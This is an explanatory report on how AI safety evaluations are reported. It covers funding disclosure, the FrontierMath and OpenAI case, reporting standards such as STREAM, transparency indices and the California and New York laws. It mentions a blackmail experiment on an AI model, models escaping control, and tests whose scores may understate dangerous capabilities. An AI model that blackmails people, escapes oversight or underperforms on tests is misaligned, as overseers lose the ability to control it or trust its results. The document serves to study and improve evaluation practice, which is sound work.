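For machine learning, the closest equivalent is Hagendorff and Meding's search of 10,772 papers, only three of which contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. This is weak evidence of undisclosed funding, because the conferences did not yet require such a statement. The search also looked only for "conflict of interest", its plural and "disclosure", so it would have missed a section headed "competing interests". Academics who thanked a company for a grant had disclosed the funding without labelling it a conflict of interest.

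Nobody appears to have audited compliance with the current NeurIPS funding rule, or disclosure in safety papers at any venue. It is therefore unknown how often safety researchers fail to disclose a tie. The 42% figure from social media research is a poor estimate for safety research, because many safety papers come from developers' own staff, whose affiliation is visible.

The effect of a different NeurIPS requirement suggests what a disclosure rule can achieve. In 2021 the conference began asking authors directly about the pay of any online workers they had hired, for example to label data, and about ethics review. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) compared papers that used such workers before and after the change. The share that disclosed payment rose from 4 of 34 in 2020 to 26 of 48 in 2021, while the share that mentioned ethics review hardly changed, at 18% and 19%.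 The direct question seems to have helped with payment, but almost half the papers still left it out. Undisclosed grants are harder to police, because a reviewer can notice when a paper describes hired workers without giving their pay, but can't see a grant that nobody mentions.

### The FrontierMath case

FrontierMath measures how good AI systems are at mathematics, not how safe they are. It still provides the clearest case in AI research of authors disclosing an important funder late, because both Epoch AI, the research group that built it, and one of Epoch AI's contractors wrote about what happened.

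OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The company could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI was free to test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly.

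The mathematicians who wrote problems for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email the problems, to prevent leaks. Epoch AI told some of them that an AI company was paying, but not which one, and told others nothing about the funding. Before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, it asked OpenAI for permission to name it, but did not get permission in time. The first four versions of the preprint did not mention OpenAI.

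On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch AI had received permission by then, and a few hours before the announcement it posted a fifth version of the preprint, in which it thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch AI did not explain there that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

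A contractor on the project made the complaint public in January 2025 in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in a reply. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funder and its access to the data, but that the group should have made openness with the mathematicians "a non-negotiable part of our agreement with OpenAI". He added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems.

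The reply left two things unclear. Besiroglu wrote as if the 50 held-back problems already existed, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that the group was still preparing them and could not yet vouch for the 25%. A few days later, Epoch AI added in a fuller statement that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The contract therefore explains why contributors did not hear OpenAI's name, but not why many of them did not know any AI company was involved.

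OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese said that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 at all. The economist Paul Romer was not satisfied with the plan for the 50 problems. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he pointed out that OpenAI would still own and see the questions. A company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them, or practise on similar ones.

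The late disclosure did harm separate from that of the deal itself, and would have done so even if nobody at OpenAI had ever opened the files. Because mathematicians did not know about the deal, they could not decide whether they wanted to work for OpenAI, nor could they ask for higher pay than they would from a non-profit. Readers in November 2024 could reasonably assume that no AI company had the answers, and those who saw the o3 score in December did not know that the company reporting it owned the test.

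The terms of the deal gave OpenAI an advantage that earlier disclosure would not have removed. It could test its models on the problems as often as it liked, while rivals had to rely on Epoch AI. Even if OpenAI never trained on the problems, it could have used the scores to choose between designs, though there is no public evidence that it did. The advantage came from access to the problems, which OpenAI could have funded without receiving. An ordinary funding statement would not have revealed this access, because such statements cover what the authors received, not what the funder got in return.

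Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to make both public. Its benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, now states that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI also publishes a list of its donors and its work with companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, with amounts for most donations but none for the company work. It discloses that it invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares.

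The terms have also changed. Epoch AI alone owns a newer collection of unsolved problems, and anyone can buy access to the programs that check solutions, though OpenAI was the only customer as of July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. In 2026, Epoch AI tested a Google system on the hardest FrontierMath problems, and it solved 23 of 48. Epoch AI's staff entered the questions, and the system's developers never saw them, according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026). In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, which is a reason to be careful with older scores regardless of who funded the benchmark.

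### Whether ties change results

The strongest evidence that funding affects findings comes from medicine and nutrition. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* cites a large review in which company-funded drug studies tended to favour the company's product. It also cites an analysis of nutrition research in which the ratio of favourable to unfavourable conclusions was about seven times as high in studies fully funded by industry as in studies with no industry funding.

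The social media study found that papers with company ties were unusually common in research on people who share misinformation, and scarce in research on how the platforms work. Companies may have steered researchers towards the behaviour of users and away from the design of their products, or they may have funded people who already preferred those questions. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell which, and they did not test whether papers with ties reached conclusions more favourable to the companies than other papers on the same topic.

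The few available results in AI research are weak or reassuring. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) examined whether a paper's funding was related to its authors' use of open or closed AI models. Engagement with open models was 3.8 percentage points lower among papers with company credits, but the difference shrank to 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from chance, among papers with complete data on the authors' countries.

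Developers have an interest in reporting high scores for their own models. To check whether this had inflated results, Epoch AI compared the scores developers reported on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with its own results for the same models. Most were close, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. This is good evidence about tests that outsiders can easily repeat, but developers may have more freedom to exaggerate on private tests or tests that depend on judgement.

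The o3 score shows how hard it is to identify the effect of an interest in a single case. When Epoch AI tested the public version of the model in April 2025, it scored about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) cites the gap as a reason to examine such claims closely. But the public version used less computing power than the one OpenAI had tested, and Epoch AI used a different selection of problems. Either could explain the gap without any misuse of the answers.

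No published study seems to have tested whether funding from a company makes safety papers more favorable to that company's models. Comparing funded papers with unfunded ones would not settle the question, because a developer can choose teams whose methods tend to give favorable results. A pooled fund could run a better test by randomly choosing which of several qualified teams receive the developer's money, having all the teams test the same model, and publishing every result.

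## Minimum contents of an evaluation report

An evaluation report describes how somebody tested an AI system and what they found. It could contain more than the threat model, the limitations and the competing interests. Test results for the hypothetical filter also depend on the filter's version, the wording of the requests, the settings of the chatbot behind it and the people or programs that judged the answers. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Audit Cards* that even a technically rigorous evaluation can offer little insight if evaluators report it selectively. They also want reports to state who the evaluators are. But a team that wrote down everything might never finish, and readers might miss the important parts, so several groups have tried to agree on what a report should contain.

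### The 2026 Delphi study

The Delphi method, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the late 1940s and early 1950s, is a way to find out what experts agree on. Participants rate the same list of items in several rounds without knowing who gave which rating. Between rounds, the organisers show them how the group answered, and they can revise their ratings. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway everyone else.

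In June 2026 a group called Evals-Consensus launched guidance for AI evaluators after a public consultation and a Delphi study, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). The guidance covers how to construct, document, maintain and use evaluations and how to report their results. Individuals and organisations around the world signed an accompanying public statement, which suggests broad support for shared practices but does not show which practices each signatory considers essential.

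A report should also account for runs that crashed. Suppose a company gives its office agent 300 tasks, 30 runs crash, and the company reports that the agent did no harm in the other 270. A reader would want to know whether the agent caused any of the crashes, perhaps by deleting a file that the test program needed. If it caused all 30 through harmful acts like this, it did harm in 10% of runs.

It is less clear whether every evaluator should have to do a small pilot run and get a check from somebody outside the team before the main test. A pilot of ten tasks costs little and has a 65% chance of exposing a fault that affects one task in ten, but only about a 10% chance of exposing one that affects one task in 100. It can also do damage if the team then adjusts the test to get a better score on the same tasks. Before anyone pays for a test, an outside check could reveal that it cannot answer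 the question it was designed for. But a small team may struggle to find a qualified person in time, especially if the model is confidential.

Evaluators can state whether they ran a pilot and whether an outsider checked the plan, even if neither is required. A reporting rule therefore does not have to settle whether these steps should be mandatory.

### Consensus and its thresholds

People who rate practices one at a time may approve of nearly all of them, which makes expert consensus on a long list less impressive. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) reports a consultation with 128 practitioners on 43 proposed requirements for audits of whether AI systems cope with unexpected conditions. The practitioners strongly supported 41 and supported the other two. The researchers removed none and added one in response to comments, bringing the total to 44.

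The number of items that pass also depends on the threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% to match it exactly. This rule applied to its ratings of who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for addressing them. The most basic requirement in the audit survey, to use standardised measures of robustness, would have failed under this rule because its median rating was 5, the highest possible, but only 83% of the practitioners agreed with it. The audit researchers still classed it as strongly supported.

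A vote on each item therefore shows which practices experts approve of, but gives little evidence of which ones they would keep if a report had room for only five. Organisers could find this out by giving each participant a fixed number of points to divide among the items, or by asking participants which omissions would make them disregard a result.

### Official guidance

Canada's AI Safety Institute has proposed a minimum of five items. They appear in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of the government department for innovation and industry. Evaluators should:

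1. explain the purpose of the test and the kind of use it applies to;
2. outline what they measured and how;
3. specify the model or system and its settings;
4. describe the limitations, including statistical uncertainty;
5. disclose potential conflicts of interest.

The first item covers much of a threat model. According to ISED's post, a test might represent typical or malicious users, and a single attempt or hundreds of rewordings of the same question. Under the fifth item, evaluators disclose their relationship with the system's developer or deployer so that readers can judge whether they need further independent tests. The post has no separate item for funding, but it would be hard to describe that relationship honestly without mentioning a payment from the developer.

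The post opens with five "key takeaways" that differ from the minimum. They leave out conflicts of interest and include withholding sensitive details instead, so an evaluator who reads only this summary would miss one of the three disclosures.

The Canadian institute belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members are government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The network completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. The document gives much more detail than the Canadian list on how to run a test. For example, it recommends that evaluators keep full logs, record the model's version and provider, and report any signs that the model recognised the test.

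| Disclosure | Canadian minimum | Network's *Best Practice* |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Partly, as the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents | Evaluators state their objectives, but threat models come up only as a help in choosing tests |
| Limitations | Yes | Yes, in the documentation that accompanies the test, along with the uncertainty of the results |
| Funding and competing interests | Conflicts of interest, including ties to the developer or deployer | No |

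The document may lack an entry on competing interests partly because of its scope. The network wrote it for outside evaluators, and it covers choosing and running tests more than presenting results. But outside evaluators can have conflicts too. The document discusses evaluations for private firms, which may well be paying for them.

*Best Practice* is also narrow in scope for safety research. It covers tests graded by a program or another AI model, mainly tests of what a model can do. It excludes attacks on safeguards, studies of how a model tends to behave, and most of the problems specific to testing agents. It therefore would not cover the test of the hypothetical filter or the blackmail experiment.

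### The American drafts

Much of the network's guidance comes from NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US standards agency. NIST's January 2026 announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes three sets of practices: setting objectives and choosing tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Adoption is voluntary, so the draft does not require reports to disclose limitations, threat models or funding. NIST also asked the public which practices mattered most and which were only emerging, so it had evidently not settled on a minimum.

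In its reply, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons points out that regulators and insurers increasingly rely on evaluation results, and asks the agency to consider readers without technical training. These readers especially need the three disclosures. An insurer may not be able to judge whether a chatbot's settings were suitable, but can understand that the developer chose all the questions.

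The Canadian post also recommends report templates, citing one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that wrote the draft. Templates save time and make reports easier to compare, but the post warns that rigid ones could encourage evaluators to game the requirements. The UK AI Security Institute says the network's members had not agreed on how flexible a template should be when the network published its first points of agreement in February 2026.

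The American centre, now called CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026), has continued to produce drafts. In November it requested comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability people gain from an AI system compared with, for example, an internet search. NIST has also drafted templates for describing AI models and datasets to the public (CADE, *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*). Separate standards cover tests of dangerous capabilities (STREAM) and outside evaluators (AEF-1).

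Agreement among official documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same institutions keep influencing one another. The American centre founded the network, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the February agreement reflects many of the centre's efforts. The network then built *Best Practice* on the American draft.

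### Reporting uncertainty

The Canadian ISED post and *Best Practice* both recommend reporting statistical uncertainty. The post gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, where the 95% confidence interval for its score on similar questions is 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly may not be any better, because the two intervals overlap.

Checking whether the confidence intervals overlap is only a rough test when both models answer the same questions. Suppose the models score 83 and 87, and the second gets everything right that the first did, plus four more. If each model were equally likely to win each of those four questions, one or the other would still win all four one time in eight. The evidence for a difference is weak even in this most favourable case. A reader needs the result for each question to do this calculation, because the totals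 do not show how many questions the models disagreed on.

Following the network's advice on preparing a test can make the score more uncertain. Evaluators often adjust the wording of questions or the model's settings to get its best performance. The network tells them to do this on one set of questions and report the score on another, because otherwise they may tune the test to the particular questions. It suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustments and 20% to 30% for the final score, though it calls this a rule of thumb and notes that a large collection does not need such a large share for adjustments. An evaluator with 100 questions might have 25 left for the final score, and a score of 21 out of 25 has an interval of about 65% to 94%. A report that gives only "84%" omits both the small size of the final sample and the amount of adjustment.

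### The Evaluation Cards audit

The best evidence on what evaluators report in practice comes from *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a project to collect that evidence automatically. The team reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, extracted 730 recommendations and grouped them into five stages: designing the test, preparing to run it, running it, maintaining it, and publishing the results. They also interviewed technical evaluators, engineers and policy staff. One author lists Evals Consensus as an affiliation and, according to an appendix, the framework was feeding into a Delphi study then in progress, so the paper and the expert consensus may not be independent.

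An Evaluation Card brings together information about a model, a test and a result. It also identifies the exact part of the test that produced the score. In one example, GPT-5's reported score of 99.4% on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, was actually for the advanced problems in a version called MATH-500. A card for the hypothetical filter could similarly show that the 98% came only from English requests.

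Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They checked whether each entry, meaning one model's result on one part of a test under one scoring rule, included a few basic details needed to repeat it. These details were the prompt and settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At least one of them was missing from 96.5% of entries. The median benchmark had information in only 10.7% of the fields the system looked for.

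The 96.5% figure would be high even if evaluators recorded many details. If they recorded each of five basic details half the time, independently of the others, about 97% of entries would lack at least one. Comparing developers with outsiders is more informative. Where both had reported results for the same test, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the reproducibility fields and developers 0.0%.

Reuel and colleagues also found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Different settings could explain many of these gaps, but readers cannot check this when reports omit the settings. The disagreements may also be unrepresentative, since people have more reason to repeat a test when they doubt the first score.

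### What automatic extraction can miss

The audit measures what reached the project's database, which may be less than evaluators published. The database gets its test results from a shared repository that volunteers help to fill. A developer might give the sampling temperature in a footnote of a model report, but if the person who entered the score did not copy it, the database has a gap. This could account for some of the difference between developers and outsiders, especially if outsiders more often use software that exports their settings.

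A language model writes the benchmark descriptions from online catalogues, code repositories and related papers. A second step checks them for factual consistency, but they could still omit a limitation discussed in an unusual place. Sources may also list the same model under different names, such as "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613". If the system fails to match the names, it will treat a result from two parties as two separate results from one party each, and the 98.2% will be too high.

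The project's website partly addresses this problem. EvalEval, the coalition behind the cards, shows missing fields alongside completed ones and gives each record a link for corrections, so a developer who disclosed the temperature can point to the disclosure. EvalEval also treats the lack of a report on a safety test as informative, which is reasonable as long as readers remember that the database may have omitted something the developer reported.

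The audit also covers far more than safety. Many of its benchmarks measure skill in mathematics, programming or general knowledge. Safety researchers may document their tests better or worse than the typical benchmark author, so neither the 96.5% nor the 10.7% is an estimate for safety publications. The missing details are also mostly technical, and an entry could include every setting without describing the attacker or naming the funder.

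### The cost of long checklists

Long lists of requirements take time that small teams may not have. If a three-person team spent 20 minutes on each of the 44 audit requirements, every report would take nearly 15 hours. Twelve reports a year would take about 176 hours, or more than a month of one person's working time. The five Canadian items would take 20 hours a year at the same rate, though a good limitations statement may need more than 20 minutes. Long lists also favour large developers, which can hire people to complete the forms.

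Reuel and colleagues argue that forms completed by hand duplicate work and have not been widely adopted in the past. The complaint is plausible, though it is partly an argument for their own system, which fills in fields automatically and accepts incomplete cards. The network admits that it does not know which of its practices evaluators with few resources should put first. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's French member advises evaluators to identify the decision a test will inform and the result that would change it, then to begin with light tests. It still expects them to make the limitations clear.

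A short list can omit details that look trivial but turn out to matter. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the randomness setting strongly affected how often repeated attacks succeeded, and an evaluator limited to five items might have left it out. Software can solve much of this problem. Programs such as Inspect record prompts, settings and answers as a test runs, so a team can publish a long technical log with little extra work. The log cannot contain what only the team knows, such as which attacker it had in mind, which results it distrusts and who suggested the test, so the team should spend its writing time on those details.

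The best arrangement is probably a short written minimum with an automatic log behind it. For each item, the team would answer or give a reason for leaving something out. The three researchers who tested Halden AI's filter in French could do this in half a page (the result and other details are invented):

| Item | What the team reports | What it leaves out, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and threat model | Whether an ordinary user writing in French can get a harmful request past the filter in one attempt | Repeated attempts, because the team ran out of time |
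| Method | 400 requests, with French-speaking graders who have no stake in Halden AI | Two requests, because they contained dangerous details |
| System | The filter's version and its standard settings | The settings of the chatbot behind it, because Halden AI keeps them confidential |
| Result and limitations | The filter stopped 372 requests, or 93% (95% interval: 90% to 95%) | How often it stops harmless requests, because the team did not measure this |
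| Funding and interests | The full statement, including Halden AI's role | Nothing |

The reasons are useful because they call for different responses. Another team can measure how often the filter stops harmless requests, but only Halden AI can release the chatbot's settings. If the team had left both cells blank, a reader would not know whether to run an experiment or write to the company.

A team could abuse this freedom by writing "confidential" in every row, but that would be visible, and an editor or a buyer could ask who had imposed the secrecy. It is harder to notice when a 100-page report omits a subject entirely, such as harmless requests.

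## Model and risk reports published by AI companies

When an AI company releases a new model, it usually publishes a model report describing its tests and safeguards. Readers have more reason to look for gaps in such a report than in most research papers, because the company that writes it also sells the model and uses the report to justify the release, often on the same day. There is also no editor or referee who can insist on changes.

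In most AI research, developers want their models to score well, but on a test of dangerous knowledge, a low score is more convenient. Testers can make a model look safer than it is without meaning to, by giving it a poor prompt, too little time or no internet access, or by leaving on safeguards that a determined user could bypass. Epoch AI's check of developers' science scores was reassuring, but it is weak evidence about tests on which developers have an incentive to score low.

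Haste can harm these reports as much as bias can. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that companies write them on tight commercial schedules, and that safety staff have sometimes had only days or hours to interpret the results before a release.

### The STREAM standard

STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its first version covers benchmarks that measure whether a model has knowledge or skills that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It does not fully cover uplift studies, or exercises in which experts attack a model's safeguards.

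The three lead authors each drafted a list of requirements, building on an earlier checklist by co-author Luca Righetti. They merged the drafts and asked 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies for comments. They chose people with experience in transparency standards, designing chemical and biological tests, or research on misuse. Five people then tried a near-final version on two recent model reports, and the team clarified the wording.

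The 23 experts gave advice but, unlike participants in a Delphi study, did not vote. STREAM is therefore its authors' judgement, improved by criticism, rather than a measured consensus. Two of the eight authors worked at METR and two at SecureBio, which makes a widely used virology test. These authors know the problems first-hand, but their employers have a stake in how companies report such tests.

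The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What the report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat, the scores that would confirm or rule out a dangerous ability, and an example question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, who or what marked the answers, and how well the markers agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards that were on, and the methods used to get the model's best performance |
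| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty, and any results under different conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, a forecast, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

Each criterion has a "minimum" and further requirements for "full credit". A report earns half a point if it meets the whole minimum, and a full point if it also meets all or most of the further requirements. If it misses any part of the minimum, it earns nothing, even if it meets some of the further requirements. Graders mark each test separately, except on interpretation, which they can mark once for the whole report. They ignore information published elsewhere, so a company that leaves out the human scores gets no credit for them,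 even if a reader could find them in the test's original paper.

McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies. This rule is severe, since a report would fail for omitting one detail about how the company recruited its human comparison group. They give half points to recognise honest but incomplete attempts by companies.

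To earn half a point for describing the threat, a company must name the type of attacker, the route to harm and the AI abilities that would help. In one of the standard's model answers, the attackers are a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree. To earn the full point, the company must also explain why the test is a suitable measure of the ability and mention any major difference between the test and real life.

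STREAM asks companies to report limitations where they arise rather than in a separate section. It asks them to give a confidence interval with each score, state whether the example question is typical, and mention anything that might have biased the human comparison group. It also asks them to predict how much the model might improve over the next three to six months as users find better prompts and tools, because a test at release can underestimate what people will later get the model to do.

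The standard's most unusual request is that companies report internal disagreements. In its example answer, three of the eight members of a safety team dispute the risk rating, and the company explains each objection and how managers responded. Few companies would like publishing this, but readers would learn much more from it than from a statement that the team had "carefully considered" the evidence.

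None of the 28 criteria covers financial ties. A company could earn full marks without disclosing that it paid the outside firm that wrote the questions, or that this firm got most of its income from the company. Readers know that the company has an interest in its own model, but they cannot guess the interests of everyone who helped to test it.

### Correcting a passage from a report

The second STREAM criterion concerns what a test score can show. To earn half a point, the company must state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. To earn a full point, it must also give the relevant range of scores, briefly justify it, and state whether it chose the range before or after running the test.

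Halden AI, the invented company from earlier sections, has now built a chatbot and tested it on 200 questions about why laboratory experiments fail. Its first draft earns nothing:

| Version | What the report contains | Points |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | "The model scored 38% on our laboratory test. We take biological risks seriously and consider the model safe to release." | 0 |
| First correction | "The model scored 38% on our laboratory test. We regard this as strong evidence that it cannot yet solve laboratory problems at an expert level." | 0.5 |
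| Second correction | "The model scored 38% on our laboratory test. Before running it, we decided that any score below 45%, the average for 20 biology students, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. A higher score would have led us to do more tests." | 1 |

A reader of the first draft cannot tell whether 38% is high or low, or whether the test affected the decision to release the model. The first correction contains a definite claim but no support for it.

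The second correction gives readers specific claims they can dispute. With 200 questions, the 95% interval for a score of 38% runs from about 32% to 45%, so the chatbot may be almost as good as the students. The students' average is also uncertain because there were only 20 of them. A biologist might add that an attacker with no training could benefit from a model that is worse than a student, in which case 45% is the wrong limit.

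Halden AI could have set the limit at 80% and earned the same point, because STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test or the decision. Readers could at least see the 80% and object to it, but they would still have to trust that the company chose the limit in advance. In several of the standard's model answers, the company addresses this problem by sending its limits to an outside body before testing.

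### How three reports from spring 2025 compared

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because these were among the most detailed reports available. Some other companies had published no report for their main model, or too little about chemical and biological tests for a useful comparison.

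All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so this was not an independent trial of the standard. As a precaution, two of them graded most of the tests separately before all three met to settle disagreements, though only one did the first grading of the Gemini report. They also sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment.

Reed and colleagues gave counts for some of the individual tests but did not calculate an overall score for each report. At most 23 of the 28 STREAM criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. For example, a company either has a human comparison group or explains why it has none.

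| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risks | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude 4 | The test with the most criteria met | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The tests with the most criteria met | 5 of 19 (26%) |

These counts are generous because they treat half a point as a success. None of the reports came close to meeting every criterion, but the companies wrote them before STREAM existed and so could not have followed its advice.

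The three companies left out different information. Only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for its virology test, but it omitted the human scores that the other two included. Each of 16 criteria was met in part by at least one test in the three reports, and each of eight was met in full by at least one. Much of the missing information was therefore the kind that a competitor had already published.

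No report met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues draw attention to three of these gaps:

- No company gave an example question from any of its tests.
- None fully described how it had tried to get the best performance from its model.
- None specified what combination of results would have led it to a different conclusion about risk.

The lack of examples mattered most for private tests. Anthropic reported a score on 33 unpublished questions about biological weapons. Without seeing an example, readers could not tell whether the model had recalled textbook facts or worked out a plan.

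The results in the Gemini report were hard to interpret because they included no human scores. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it performed well. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test, but overall the results look more worrying with the human scores than without them.

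In the o3 report, the choice of test format may have hidden progress. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor, o1, on a version of the virology test that required picking one correct answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio later used its recommended version, which required identifying every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version may have been near the limit of what it could measure, so a better model could not score higher. OpenAI stated which version it had used but not how that might affect the results. It could not have compared its method with SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the report, but it could have warned that the test might be too easy.

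These models are now several generations old, so the counts don't show what reports from late 2026 contain. Reed and colleagues already had the impression that reports were getting more detailed. Readers can check a current report for the three gaps in a few minutes by looking for a sample question, the prompts and tools the testers used, and an explanation of what would have changed the company's conclusion.

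### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is much broader than STREAM, which examines one kind of test closely. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources behind a company's main model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 how people use it.

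Seven companies answered the questions themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, the researchers searched public sources with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 89.4% before discussing their differences. The companies then had a chance to respond, which raised the average score by nearly ten points, so the index partly measures how much each company cooperated.

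Companies' average transparency score in 2025 was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that companies have become less transparent. They may be right, but the drop in the average is weak evidence because the scoring changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same, several others became stricter, and 55 were new. Every company also supplied its own report in 2024, while nearly half did not in 2025. Wan and colleagues' examples of companies that stopped publishing information are better evidence. AI21 Labs, for instance, gave figures for its computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

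The overall score is also a poor guide to safety reporting, because only five of the 100 indicators are in the section on risks. The average there was 32%, compared with 40% for the section on what models can do:

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| The level of risk it would find unacceptable | 7 |
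| Outside parties it hired to assess risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published when the model came out | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Risk tests that outsiders could repeat | 1 |

Only four companies published risk results on time: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Reed and colleagues found enough in Google's Gemini report to grade, but Google may have been left out of this group because the index requires companies to publish risk results at the same time as the model.

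A company can do well on the Foundation Model Transparency Index and badly on STREAM, or the reverse. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 60% on risks in the index, but each company's report met fewer than half of the applicable STREAM criteria for some of its tests. An indicator of whether a company published risk results cannot distinguish a careful account from a single percentage. The project's official page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), covers the December 2025 edition, and a 2026 edition does not seem to have appeared.

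Kevin Klyman, one of the index's lead researchers, started a job at Google in October 2025. The paper discloses this on its first page and adds that the team had finalised the scores by then and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. Most of the companies' reports give less information about their testers' competing interests.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it does not cover capable models trained with less. Most of its risk-related duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

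According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database entry for the law, these larger companies must publish summaries of four things by the time they release a new frontier model:

1. their assessments of catastrophic risks from the model;
2. the results of those assessments;
3. the extent to which outside evaluators were involved;
4. other steps they took to follow their own safety framework.

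A model report meets the requirement if it contains this information. "Catastrophic" covers only a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, acting criminally without supervision or escaping control. A report could therefore comply without mentioning fraud, bad medical advice or harm to one person at a time.

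The law doesn't require companies to report a model's limitations. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the reports as covering them, but the enacted text requires only the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use. The law also doesn't specify how much detail a summary needs, so Halden AI's first draft, which gave the 38% figure without further detail, might be enough.

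Another provision, which bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, may do more to get limitations reported. It exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A company might violate it by calling a test result reassuring when it knew the test was too easy. Only the state's Attorney General can sue over a violation, and the maximum penalty is $1 million, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company large enough to face it. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

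In December 2026, companies were still preparing for New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains that the act uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's law, but gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a serious safety incident. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework that covers outside evaluation, and make extra disclosures when they release a model. According to National Law Review's compliance guide, *New York RAISE Act*, the penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

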